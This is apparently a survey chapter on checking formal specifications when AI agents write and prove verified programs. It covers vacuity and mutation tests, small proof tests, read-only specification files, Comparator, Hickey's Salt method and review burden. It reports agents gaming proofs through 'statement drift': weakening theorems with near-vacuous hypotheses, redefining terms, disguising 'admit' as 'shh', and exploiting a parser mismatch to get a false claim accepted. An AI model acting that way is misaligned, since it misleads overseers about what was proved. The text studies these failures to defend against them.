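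A library helps only if the agent uses it. Theorem's Lean translation is about four times as long as the Rocq original, and Jason Gross, who led the project, calls it "non-idiomatic" in his announcement, *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (2026). Theorem suspects that this is partly because rewriting standard definitions was easier for its models than reusing the library's. The equivalence proofs made the rewriting safe, because each new definition had to match the original. An agent that specifies a new program has no original to match, so somebody has to check each definition it rewrites.

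## Testing a specification before relying on it

No proof can show that a specification matches what people wanted, but people and agents can test it much as they test a program. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) tested the specifications of six real systems that already had correctness proofs, including an Amazon encryption library and a SAT solver. It found ten faults, with at least one in each system.

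### Four kinds of fault

Suppose a program receives a list of race times in seconds and has to return the winning time. A good specification has the precondition that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the result occurs in the list and is no larger than any entry. Here are four ways to get it wrong:

| Fault | Faulty version | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The result is no larger than any entry | For [52, 49, 55], it accepts the wrong output 0 |
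| Too strong | The result occurs in the list and is smaller than every other entry | For [49, 49, 55], it rejects the right output 49 |
| Vacuous | The precondition also requires every time to be at least 60 and at most 30 | It rejects [52, 49, 55] and every other non-empty list |
| About the wrong thing | The result occurs in the list and is no smaller than any entry | A reader compares it with the word "winning" |

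Only the overly strong version makes the attempted proof fail, while the other three let a wrong program pass. Every program passes the vacuous version, because a proof may assume that the precondition holds, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. The last version is precise and satisfiable, but the formula alone doesn't show that it picks the slowest runner.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuity" to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues, who noticed that a formula can hold merely because its "if" part is never true. According to Goldweber and colleagues, Notional Finance found in January 2022 that a deployed smart contract allowed double spending even though it had been verified. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed this.

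A specification can also lack a postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published system for generating verified programs and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the system's prompt had none either, so the model was following its instructions. Dafny still checked other properties of these programs, such as termination, but not whether they returned the right answer.

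### Finding an input that meets the precondition

The easiest check is to take one input the program should handle and confirm that the precondition accepts it. For the race times, [52, 49, 55] is enough to expose the swapped limits.

An automatic verifier can test a specification without anyone choosing an input. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a tool that writes specifications for Rust code. After a successful verification, the tool adds the postcondition "false" and runs the verifier again. No result can satisfy "false", so the second run should fail. If it succeeds, the precondition is impossible to satisfy.

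In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use Verus to try to prove that a specification's precondition is always false or that its postcondition is always true. Either proof establishes that the specification is faulty. Failing to find a proof is not evidence that the specification is good, because the solver may have missed one. Finding an input that satisfies the precondition is better evidence, because it proves that the precondition is not always false.

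Vempaty and colleagues use a purely textual check that takes less than 10 milliseconds. A program passes if it has a postcondition that mentions at least one predicate or function from the separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval programs passed. The check is crude because it rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts a predicate that is true of everything.

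Checking that a precondition accepts one valid input is a weak test, because the precondition might still allow only lists of three entries, or allow inputs that the program was never meant to receive. Agarwal and colleagues found that two models, when specifying a contest problem about rectangles, had left out the guarantee that at least *n* − 1 of the *n* rectangles share a common point. A correct program relies on that guarantee, so nobody could prove the program correct without it.

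A precondition that allows too many inputs does no harm to the program if the proof still succeeds, because the guarantee then covers more inputs than necessary. In an example from *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a model failed to exclude empty arrays, but its program handled them safely.

### Trying known right and wrong outputs

The next check is whether the specification accepts outputs known to be correct and rejects outputs known to be wrong. COINS and Verus-SpecBench used this check for scoring. It takes almost no work if the postcondition can run. *VeriContest* (2026) describes a benchmark that converts postconditions into executable Rust, with human experts handling the cases where the conversion fails.

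An existing program can supply correct outputs. *P³* (2026) describes a system that runs the original Python, Rust, C, C++ or Java software and passes its inputs and outputs to Lean. The system then alters these pairs to get incorrect ones.

Altered outputs are easy to produce, but even a weak specification rejects many of them. In a problem requiring pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification requiring only that the two numbers not both be even. The wrong pair (3, 6) exposes this mistake because the specification accepts it, while (2, 4) is rejected and so doesn't reveal the problem. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model start from a flaw that a weak postcondition might have, such as not requiring the result to be the best possible, and then write a wrong answer that this flaw would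 let through.

Output tests catch many errors that verifiers miss. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had models write 13,716 Verus files for 762 tasks, each with a program, a specification and a proof. Tests on known inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the files Verus had accepted. Verus could prove the specification equivalent to the reference in only 63.2% of the files that passed these tests. Some of the rest may also be correct, but many probably differ from the reference on inputs the tests didn't include.

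Output tests miss untested cases, and they also miss any misunderstanding that the test writer shares with the specification's author. Someone who thinks the highest time wins the race will list 55, the highest time, as the right output, so a specification with the same mistake will pass.

### Small proof-oriented tests

Testing a specification against a few wrong outputs leaves all the others untested. In April 2026, Swamy and Lahiri of Microsoft described a kind of test that covers every possible output for one input, in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*. They call the method "folklore". Goldweber and colleagues had already used proofs about specific inputs and outputs. Writing these proofs by hand took too much work to do at scale, but agents can now write them.

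Swamy and Lahiri explain the method with insertion sort. The postcondition of their verified program requires the output to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input. It also limits the number of operations. The test has three steps:

1. It creates an array containing 3, 1 and 2.
2. It calls the verified sorting program.
3. It proves that the array now contains 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

The proof in the third step can use the sorting program's postcondition but not its code. It therefore needs a short lemma that [1, 2, 3] is the only sorted permutation of [3, 1, 2]. If the postcondition didn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, it would also allow [0, 0, 0], and the proof would be impossible. The test also proves that sorting took at most three counted operations, the value of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* = 3.

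The second step also checks the precondition. A verified program can call another only if the input is proved to meet the other's precondition, so a precondition that no input can meet would make the test fail at the call. The test also compiles to C and checks the array when it runs, which can reveal mistaken assumptions about the program's environment. The operation counter exists only in the proof, so running the test doesn't check it.

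Agents wrote such tests for AutoCLRS, a collection of verified algorithms from a standard textbook. Agents had also written the collection, which *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) calls "far from polished". The first round of tests exposed gaps in the specifications of eight algorithms. The specification of breadth-first search, for instance, didn't guarantee shortest paths.

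One gap was in the specification of a fixed-size hash table. The table's insertion function returns true if it stores an entry and false if it doesn't, because the table may be full. The specification described the table correctly in both cases but didn't limit when the function could return false, so a program that never stored anything would have satisfied it. The test exposed this gap because the agent couldn't prove that inserting one entry into an empty table with three slots would succeed.

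The specification of Prim's algorithm had a more serious gap. The algorithm should find the set of connections with the smallest total weight that links all points of a network. The test used a triangle whose sides have weights 1, 2 and 3, where the answer is the first two sides, with a total weight of 3. The agent couldn't prove this because the postcondition, a predicate called `prim_correct`, only restricted the sizes of the arrays and a few of their values. A reader who went by the predicate's name would have missed the gap. After several rounds of repairs, the agents could prove the expected result.

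Swamy and Lahiri judged the specifications of the other 44 algorithms precise enough, but warn that it would be "hasty" to rely on this judgement. A small test may not involve every part of a specification. Agents that write both the specification and its tests could also fit one to the other, for example by specifying sorting only for lists of three entries. The researchers haven't seen this happen, but suggest assigning the tests to separate agents and hiding the tests from the agents that write the specification.

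The tests need reviewing too, although they are easier to read than an abstract specification because they are small and concrete. In the insertion-sort example, Swamy and Lahiri's explanation gives the array as [3, 2, 1], but the code creates [3, 1, 2]. The mistake is harmless here because both arrays have the same sorted version.

A failed proof that a specification rules out a particular unwanted output may just lack a step, so Goldweber and colleagues recommend trying to prove that the specification allows that output. If that proof succeeds, the specification is certainly faulty.

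### Changing the program or the specification

Another check is to take a program that has already been proved correct, change it so that it behaves differently, and run the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification allows both behaviours. In the race example, a program changed to return 0 would still satisfy the weak specification, because 0 is less than or equal to every entry.

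*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to strengthen specifications of C programs. The tool generates variants of a program that behave differently from the original and counts how many the verifier rejects. It shows the model the variants that the verifier accepts, as behaviour that a stronger specification should exclude, and repeats this until the verifier rejects enough of them or it reaches a limit.

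This count can overstate a specification's strength, because Ma and colleagues treat a variant as refuted whenever the verifier can't prove it. The proof can fail even if the specification allows the variant, because a loop invariant written for the original program may no longer fit the changed loop. The method also assumes that the original program is correct. If the program wrongly returns the slowest time and the specification requires the same, most changes will break the proof and the specification will look strong.

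A changed program that still passes verification doesn't always reveal a mistake in the specification. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports on 500 such changes to software that agents had written and verified. Of the 492 changed programs that compiled, 396 (80.5%) failed verification. An agent classified the other 96. It judged 10 equivalent to the original and found that 32 only made a program reject more than before, which the specification deliberately allowed. Another 19 were in example functions with no postcondition, or one that the changed function still met.

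The method also revealed a serious omission in the specification. The verified programs check other programs' proofs and print whether each proof is valid. Six hand-written changes made them print the wrong result but still passed verification, because the specification covered the decision about validity but not what the programs printed. After Philipp's agents extended the specification to the printing step, these six changes and 17 similar ones failed verification.

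Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead of the program. They automatically generate stronger versions of it and test whether the original proof still succeeds. For the weak race specification, one stronger version would add that the result must occur in the list. A correct program already meets this requirement, so the proof would still succeed, and the developer would see that the program guarantees more than the specification requires. The developer must then decide whether the difference is intended. For a factoring program it may well be, because the specification can deliberately leave the order of the factors unspecified.

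### Writing a second specification

Two authors can independently write specifications for the same task, and someone can then try to prove them equivalent, as in CLEVER. Wang, Jiang and colleagues divide the proof into four statements. With *P* and *Q* for the precondition and postcondition of the new specification, *P*₀ and *Q*₀ for those of the reference, and ⇒ for "implies", they are:

*P* ⇒ *P*₀, *P*₀ ⇒ *P*, *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀, and *Q*₀ ⇒ *Q*.

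Checking the four statements separately helps locate a difference between two specifications. In one task, the program has to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's postcondition required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to belong to the collection, so it accepted [9] for the collection containing [1, 2] and [3]. The third statement fails and the other three hold, so the new postcondition is weaker than the reference.

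A failed proof of equivalence doesn't show which specification is wrong, and the two may not really differ. After the comparison suggested that some reference specifications were faulty, Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 of the 762 references and labelled 36 as probably defective. They repaired one as a demonstration, and 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

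Only 42.3% of the files that Verus had accepted also passed the checks for vacuity, the tests on inputs and outputs, and the comparison with the reference.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues compare two versions of each specification on a larger scale. A system of models wrote Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems, each with a declarative postcondition for proofs and an executable one for tests. Lean could derive the executable version automatically for about a third of the problems. For the rest, a model wrote it separately, and an agent later had to prove that both versions agree on all valid inputs. These proofs had a median length of 112 lines and took about eight minutes each.

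The attempts exposed errors in 31 problems, all of which had already passed the tests and a review by other models. Most of the errors were in the declarative postcondition, which the tests had never run because they used only the executable version.

However, the two versions were not independent, because the model wrote the executable one to match the declarative one. A misunderstanding in the declarative version could carry over to the executable one, and the proof of equivalence would still succeed. Having different authors write the two versions reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because they may misread the same sentence in the same way.

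### Reading the specification against its source

The most labor-intensive check is to have a person compare the specification with the text it came from. Wang, Yuan and colleagues did this for 300 problems they wanted to use as a benchmark. One of them, who had experience with Lean, compared every precondition, postcondition and program with the problem description, without help from a model. To record an error, the reviewer had to provide a test case that exposed it, an explanation and a corrected file that compiled.

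The review found confirmed errors in 21 of the 300 problems, and an attempt to prove a program correct found an error in one more, for a total of 22 (7.3%). Ten of the errors were in programs. The error rate was 9.7% for easy problems and 5.5% for hard ones, perhaps only because mistakes in hard problems are harder to see.

For errors in specifications alone, the researchers also counted those that the attempted equivalence proofs had found. This gives 14 problems, not all of which are among the 22:

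| Found by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Review and proof attempt | 3 |
| Proof attempt only | 2 |

In the nine problems in the first row, Lean had already accepted a proof that the two postconditions agree, but both were wrong. The two in the last row had passed the human review. In one, the model had written a clause of the form "for every *i*, *i* < *n* → *A* ↔ *B*". A reader would naturally take this to mean that *A* and *B* are equivalent whenever *i* < *n*, but Lean groups it as (*i* < *n* → *A*) ↔ *B*. For any *i* that is not below *n*, the part in brackets is automatically true, so the clause also requires *B* there, which made the postcondition reject every output.

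The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many errors neither method found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The review found 12 faulty problems, the proof attempts found 5, and 3 were in both groups. The proof attempts thus found a quarter of the errors known from the review. If they also found a quarter of all errors, the total is:

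12 × 5 / 3 = 20.

With 14 errors known, about 6 would remain unseen. This estimate is simple arithmetic, not a finding of the study, and it assumes that the two methods are independent. They probably aren't, because the proof attempts can't detect a mistake that both postconditions share, while a reader can. The estimate is too high if the methods tend to find different errors, and too low if both tend to miss the same difficult ones. The counts are also so small that an overlap of 4 errors instead of 3 would lower the estimate to 2 unseen errors, and an overlap of 2 would raise it to 15.

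Models can do the reading more cheaply, but in this project they found little that the tests had missed. The model that judged each faulty part missed every error that people or proofs later found there.

Two of the researchers also read 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that had passed the automatic checks. They judged 90 to be correct. The other ten had preconditions that allowed inputs the problem excludes. For instance, a model had left out the problem's guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits. Random tests had missed these errors because they rarely produced an input near the missing limit. The reviewers agreed on all 20 specifications that both of them read, but they could both have missed the same mistakes.

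### Checkers for untrusted solvers

Philipp's project of November 2026 applied most of these checks to a large body of software. It started from a weakness of automatic verifiers. If their solver finds values that make a formula false, anyone can check them, but if the solver reports that no such values exist, there is nothing to check. Philipp's agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, therefore modified existing solvers to produce a certificate, a list of small reasoning steps. The agents also wrote checkers for these certificates and proved that the checkers never accept a false claim.

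A person read the specifications, but not the programs or the proofs, to judge whether the specifications matched the intention. Other agents searched the specifications for counterexamples, and every counterexample became a permanent test. For one kind of logic program, the agents also used the specification to compute the answers to 958 small examples, and all of the answers matched those of the solver clingo.

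The specification that caused the most trouble was the formal definition of a language that Verus uses internally. A program called the validator used this definition to check that Verus sent its solver the right query. The definition went through six reviews and failed four of them, although the validator had reported complete success each time. The reviewers found, among other problems, that the definition allowed false assumptions.

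In the fourth round, a reviewing agent got a false claim accepted. Two trusted programs read the same text. The validator confirmed that the text stated the right question, and the certificate checker confirmed that the answer was right. But the programs split one specially constructed symbol differently, so the checker had approved an answer to a different question from the one the validator had approved. No proof covered this mismatch, because each program was judged by its own reading of the text. The agents changed the validator to follow the checker's rules, then compared the two readings on two million randomly generated or altered inputs and found no further differences.

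Philipp found a fault in the established checker drat-trim that shows how much can depend on such a detail. A formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false can be satisfied. But if the file has "010" instead of "10", drat-trim reads the number as octal, which makes it 8. The formula then appears to require variable 8 to be both true and false, so drat-trim accepts a "proof" that it is contradictory.

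The solver Sundance made a similar mistake with whole statements. In one test, the input states that *x* = 1, withdraws this, and then states that *x* = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that *x* can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid, although it was about the wrong problem. He reports faults in three proof checkers and several solvers. One of the solvers is clasp, the part of clingo that does the solving, so agreement with clingo is useful but not conclusive evidence for a specification.

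Published standards had faults too. In SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers, the definition of one remainder operation has a misplaced parenthesis and can't be read as a formula. Another definition, for converting bits to a floating-point number, gives different results from the widely used solver z3 on 12,867 inputs when read literally. Philipp's specifications follow the evidently intended meaning and record the difference. A reader who checked them only word for word against the standard would have judged the correct version wrong.

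Philipp doesn't claim that the reviews found every problem. One reviewed specification requires only that every claim the checker accepts is true, so a checker that rejected some valid certificates would still satisfy it. He calls the reviewing agents independent because they worked without seeing one another's output, but almost all of them used the same model and may have missed the same problems. He suggests using a model from a different family for one agent in each pair.

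## Keeping the specification fixed while the agent works

A well-tested specification is useful only if the agent's proof is about that specification. An agent that can't prove a theorem may change it, add an assumption or leave part of it unproved, and the file may still compile. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical proofs, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, restricted the domain or proved a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem.

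Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, call this statement drift. Their agents formalised a theorem from quantum complexity theory in Lean, which took 63 days and 126,367 lines. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 target statements were not yet fully formalised, although the project seemed nearly finished because only the main theorem still contained a `sorry`. One lemma assumed the existence of the object it was supposed to construct. Elsewhere, an agent had defined one expression as another when it was supposed to prove them equal. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of unfinished proofs rose from one to ten.

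### A hypothesis that leaves almost nothing to prove

Take again a bank that stores balances as natural numbers. An agent has to prove that a transfer leaves the total unchanged:

```lean
def transfer (a b amount : Nat) : Nat × Nat :=
  (a - amount, b + amount)

theorem transfer_conserves (a b amount : Nat) :
    (transfer a b amount).1 + (transfer a b amount).2 = a + b := by
  sorry
```

The theorem is false for this program, because Lean's subtraction stops at zero and an overdraft therefore raises the total. The agent could correct the program so that it refuses such transfers. Or it could add a hypothesis, which a comparison with the original would show like this:

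```diff
- theorem transfer_conserves (a b amount : Nat) :
+ theorem transfer_conserves (a b amount : Nat) (h : a + amount ≤ a) :
      (transfer a b amount).1 + (transfer a b amount).2 = a + b
```

The hypothesis *a* + *amount* ≤ *a* holds only if the amount is 0, so the theorem now covers only transfers of 0, even though the hypothesis looks like a routine balance check. Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and the list of axioms the proof uses contains nothing unusual, because a hypothesis is part of the statement and not an axiom.

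Tools can make the comparison automatically. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation for an online Lean checker, gives an example in which the checker received a proof of 1 = 1 instead of the required proof of 2 = 2 and reported that the theorem "does not match expected signature". For the transfer theorem, such a report would show the extra condition.

The comparison also has to include every definition the statement depends on. If the specification used a function `total` to add up the balances, an agent could redefine `total` to always return 0, and the theorem would then be true for any program.

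### A procedure for the work

The following steps make such changes hard to miss:

1. Agree the requirements in prose, including what the program should refuse to do.
2. Write and test the formal specification before the agent writes the program.
3. Keep the approved version where the agent can't edit it, and compare the agent's version with it.
4. Run a tool outside the agent's workspace that lists every axiom, unproved assumption and unfinished proof.
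5. Show a reviewer every change to the statement or to a definition it depends on.

*Turing Agent* (2026) describes a system that assigns the second step to a separate agent. That agent searches Mathlib and CSLib for definitions, writes the statement and has it reviewed. The main theorem and its definitions then stay fixed while other agents work on the proof.

For the third and fourth steps, *Comparator*, a checker from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, takes one file containing the trusted statement and another from the agent. It builds both in a sandbox and checks that the theorem and all definitions used in its statement are the same in each. It also rejects any axiom that the user hasn't allowed and runs the proof through the kernel again. The user must not have compiled the agent's file beforehand, because doing so could have altered the trusted file.

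A theorem about a program refers to the program's definition, which can't stay fixed because the agent has to write it. Comparator lets the user leave such a definition open and requires only that its name and type match and that it uses no forbidden axioms. Lean FRO warns that agents can game many tasks with open definitions, so somebody must review what they fill in. In the bank example, a `transfer` that never moves any money would satisfy the original theorem.

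*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Verus that separates the roles more strictly. The agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the scripts that accept them run under three different user accounts, and only the scripts can add work to the main version. The scripts let the proving agent add proofs and auxiliary definitions but not change anything that defines the problem. They also reject new commands that accept a claim without proof, even disguised ones, such as Verus's `admit` imported under the name `shh`.

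In *ProsaBuddy*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's Rocq file with a stored copy and keep the libraries read-only. They acknowledge that nobody has formally verified this audit, which relies on the compiler, a plugin and their own script as well as the kernel.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gives an agent three hours and 40 iterations to prove a theorem without changing a byte of its statement. If the agent fails, the theorem remains open and the agent leaves notes for the next attempt. *RAIN* (2026) points out that an agent's report of success doesn't show that the file contains a complete proof.

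### The Salt method

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a procedure called the Salt method. Hickey used it for five weeks in July and August 2026 to direct a small group of Claude agents, which produced a large Lean library of number theory, a verified compiler and a partly verified chip design.

The process starts with a prose objective, followed by a critical review for contradictions, gaps and cases that the objective deliberately excludes. In a recorded interview, the person then settles what the program should do. The answers are used to write complete prose requirements, and both the specification and the program are based on those requirements. The acceptance criteria are recorded before the work begins, so nobody can redefine success afterwards. In the bank example, the interviewer might ask what should happen when the amount exceeds the balance.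 If the recorded answer is "refuse the transfer", an agent can't later present a new hypothesis as a reading of the requirements.

The agents return five artifacts:

- the implementation;
- the specification;
- a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification;
- tests, including some designed to check that the proof would fail for a wrong program;
- certificates, which restate the specification in simpler terms.

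The certificates are for readers who can't follow the full formal development. The kernel checks that the proved specification implies each certificate, so a certificate can be weaker than what the agents proved but not stronger. For the bank, a certificate could state that moving 5 from an account with 10 to an account with 20 leaves 30 in total. This follows from the original theorem but not from the weakened one, which applies only if 10 + 5 ≤ 10. However, an agent that chose the certificate after weakening the theorem could use a transfer of 0, which the weakened theorem does cover. Certificates therefore protect better if the acceptance criteria list them in advance.

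Hickey's rules forbid weakening a statement to obtain a proof. Changing a statement counts as a design decision, which the agents that write programs and proofs may not make. A theorem may depend on an unproved hypothesis if the hypothesis is named in the statement and is recorded either as still to be proved or as belonging to another field, such as semiconductor physics. No hypothesis that is still to be proved may remain in the final product.

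Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. This is weak evidence that the statements were right, since the kernel would have rejected incorrect proofs anyway. His log of errors caught during the mathematical work is more informative. Its numbering reaches 256, and it includes errors in statements, but he had classified only the first 78 entries, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were in statements. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods who worked alone, and he doesn't claim that others would get similar results.

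### Hickey's four gates

Hickey's November proposal, *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), would make specification files read-only while agents write the program. Each change would also have to pass four automated gates before a person reviews it. Reviewers would then read only specifications and measurements, which Hickey estimates would reduce their work by more than 90%.

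The table shows how each gate would handle the weakened transfer theorem. Hickey says the checks for axioms, vacuity and mutation are in daily use in his Lean project.

| Gate | What it does | What exists | Weakened transfer theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-only view | Shows reviewers only changes to public specifications and shared types | Not on his list of built parts | The reviewer sees the new hypothesis |
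| Axioms and well-formedness | Rejects unproved claims and requires a proof that the specification is meaningful | Axiom check built; the separate proof belongs to a logic he proposes | Passes |
| Vacuity and mutation | Requires an input that meets the precondition, then puts bugs in the program and expects the proof to fail | Built for Lean; proposed for a new language for agents | Passes the vacuity check, fails the mutation check |
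| Examples and measurements | Requires the specification to imply examples that another agent took from the prose; measures speed and memory | Not on his list of built parts | Fails on any example with a positive amount |

The vacuity check passes because a transfer of 0 meets the precondition. The mutation check reveals the problem, because a program that credits the receiver with twice the amount still satisfies the weakened theorem. A team that used only the axiom and vacuity checks would miss this change. Hickey also includes a scorecard in which a message router passes every check, but its figures are illustrative and don't measure how many weakened specifications the checks would stop.

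### When the specification has to change

Some changes to a specification should be allowed, because a failed proof often means that the specification is wrong or impossible to meet. Strelbytska and colleagues had models translate 16,459 pairs of system descriptions and properties from TLA+ into Verus. The models judged 2,851 of the properties (17%) unprovable. Some were false, but more often their truth depended on an assumption missing from the description, such as one that appeared only in a configuration file. Some of these judgements may be wrong, because the researchers can't reliably distinguish a false property from one that is hard to prove.

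One case shows why somebody has to check an agent's claim that a theorem is false. The theorem was that a protocol never elects two leaders in the same term. The proving agent gave a ten-step counterexample, but the reviewing agent found that the protocol's rules didn't allow the first step. The proving agent then proved the theorem in one more iteration. The proof showed that, with two or more computers, none could ever become a candidate, so no election could take place. The specification therefore still needed repair.

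A legitimate change to a specification should therefore meet four conditions:

1. The agent stops and gives evidence, such as a counterexample or a proof that no program can comply.
2. Somebody other than that agent checks the evidence.
3. The person responsible for the requirements decides whether to change the program, the specification or the requirements.
4. The record keeps the old version, the new version and the reason.

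In the bank example, a transfer of 5 from an account with 3 shows that the program doesn't satisfy the theorem, but not which of them is wrong. A program that refuses overdrafts would satisfy it, so the specification can be met. The bank could still choose to add the precondition *amount* ≤ *a*, but then all code that calls `transfer` would have to check the balance first. Because that choice affects the rest of the system, the agent shouldn't make it just to get an easier proof.

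Projects differ in how much they let agents decide. In Lu and colleagues' project, human supervisors decided whether to correct the published proof or repair the formal version. One of their corrections to the main theorem added the condition that a sampling parameter *k* be greater than zero. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) lets agents correct a wrong sign or add a missing premise before the proving stage. The agents then repeat the checks, log the correction, and send harder cases to a person. This saves time, but the hypothesis *a* + *amount* ≤ *a* could also pass as a missing premise, so a person should at least read the log. Strelbytska and colleagues say it is still difficult to decide when an added assumption is fair.

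If the agent neither proves the theorem nor finds evidence against it, the team can give it more help or divide the specification into smaller parts. For urgent repairs, Hickey proposes checking the unproved condition while the program runs and recording it as a debt until an agent proves it. The bank's program would then stop if a transfer changed the total, and the theorem would stay unchanged and still need a proof.

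### What to reread after a change

When a statement changes, people have to reread it in full, compare it with the prose requirements, and correct the requirements if the decision changed them. They also have to review any other specifications that depend on the statement. When Lu and colleagues restored a statement, they withdrew the "complete" mark from the results that relied on it. Nobody has to reread the proofs, because the kernel can check them again.

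How much people have to reread depends on the change. A stricter precondition affects every caller, and a weaker postcondition affects everyone who relied on the old guarantee. If an agent can prove that the new specification implies the old one, no guarantee has been lost, although the new version may require more than people want. For the weakened transfer theorem, an agent can prove only that the old specification implies the new one.

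A stricter definition of "sorted" strengthens theorems that prove a list is sorted but weakens those that assume it. When a definition changes, a reviewer therefore needs a list of all statements that use it, directly or through other definitions. The tests, certificates and vacuity checks also have to run again, because a new condition that is harmless on its own can contradict an existing one.

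## How much a human still has to read

Even if a team tests its specification well and guards it against changes, somebody still has to read it and judge whether it matches what people wanted. Researchers usually measure the amount of this reading, called the review burden, in lines, and some figures are very low. For one verified attack on a common cryptographic standard, a reader who trusts the shared definitions has to read 0.09% of the code. The meaning of such a figure depends on which lines the researchers count and what they compare them with.

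### Which lines to count

A reader needs to read the statement of the final theorem and its statement dependencies, which are the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on. The reader can skip the proofs and the body of the program, because neither has to be trusted. The review burden is the number of lines in the theorem statement and its dependencies, excluding any the reader already trusts.

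This Lean file proves that merging the first two accounts in a bank's list leaves the total unchanged:

```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | b :: bs => b + total bs

def Conserves (program : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ accounts, total (program accounts) = total accounts

def mergeFirst : List Nat → List Nat
  | a :: b :: rest => (a + b) :: rest
  | accounts => accounts

theorem mergeFirst_ok : Conserves mergeFirst := by
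  intro accounts
  match accounts with
  | [] => rfl
  | [_] => rfl
  | a :: b :: rest => exact Nat.add_assoc a b (total rest)
```

The statement takes one line, but to understand it the reader also needs the definition of `Conserves`, the definition of `total` that it depends on, and the first line of `mergeFirst`, which gives its type. Together these are seven of the 14 lines. The other seven are the body of the program and the proof. `List` and `Nat` come from Lean itself, which readers normally trust.

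### A five-line theorem that rests on 3,000 lines

In larger projects the chain of definitions can be very long. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-QuantumAlg*, present a Lean framework in which AI agents wrote nine quantum algorithms and proved them correct. One of these is phase estimation, which measures how far a given operation rotates a quantum state. Its final theorem takes five lines, and states only that some algorithm solves the phase estimation problem. Almost everything a reader wants to know is in three other definitions:

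- `Problem` lists the allowed inputs, the acceptable answers, the required probability of success, and the limits on operations, memory and time. For phase estimation with *t* binary digits, the answer may be off by at most 2⁻ᵗ of a full turn, and the algorithm must be this accurate with a probability of at least 4/π², about 41%.
- The execution model lists the operations that an algorithm may use and what each of them does.
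- `Solves` connects an algorithm to a problem through seven conditions, such as reaching the required probability and staying within each limit.

`Solves` depends on a general definition of what happens when a quantum program runs, including measurements, probabilities and memory. Someone reading the phase estimation theorem from scratch would have to read roughly 3,150 lines, of which about 2,860 are for this general definition.

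`Solves` calculates an algorithm's cost from the same run whose result it checks, so a reader doesn't have to check for every algorithm that the proofs of cost and correctness are about the same circuit. Without `Solves`, an agent could prove that a circuit of three CNOT gates, which are basic quantum operations, swaps two quantum bits, and then "prove" the cost by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, an equation that doesn't refer to the circuit.

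The count stops at an algorithm's type, which is justified only if the problem doesn't depend on the algorithm. Suppose people want a circuit with at most 100 CNOT gates and the agent's circuit has 1,000. If the agent defines the limit as "the number of CNOT gates in this circuit", the condition becomes 1,000 ≤ 1,000 and the proof succeeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore tell reviewers to read the parts of the algorithm that such a definition uses, but the program that counts the lines leaves those parts out.

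### Nine algorithms on one framework

The table shows how much a human still has to read for each of the nine algorithms. The percentages come from Zhang and colleagues, and the approximate line counts follow from them. Both leave out Mathlib, which the researchers trust, including its conventions.

| Algorithm | All code, in lines | To read if the framework is trusted | To read from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
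| Deutsch–Jozsa | 25,858 | 0.17% (44) | 11.86% (3,070) |
| Bernstein–Vazirani | 25,808 | 0.13% (34) | 11.85% (3,060) |
| Grover search | 37,742 | 0.21% (79) | 8.38% (3,160) |
| Phase estimation | 29,374 | 0.29% (85) | 10.72% (3,150) |
| Amplitude estimation | 45,087 | 0.24% (108) | 7.13% (3,210) |
| Order finding | 54,070 | 0.29% (157) | 6.23% (3,370) |
| Discrete logarithm | 82,505 | 0.72% (594) | 6.24% (5,150) |
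| Attack on RSA-2048 | 192,975 | 0.43% (830) | 2.29% (4,420) |
| Attack on P-256 | 309,481 | 0.09% (280) | 1.41% (4,360) |

The percentages are a poor way to compare algorithms. The attack on P-256, an elliptic curve used in cryptography, has a much lower percentage than Deutsch–Jozsa when read from scratch, but a human has to read about 1,300 more lines. Its percentage is low because the rest of its code is so long. The researchers point out that importing code the theorem never uses would also lower the percentage without reducing the amount to read.

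The figures for a trusted framework also depend on where definitions are stored. The P-256 theorem uses about 1,050 lines of ready-made components, which count as part of the framework. Moving a definition from an algorithm's own files into the framework would lower the algorithm's count, but someone would still have to read the definition once.

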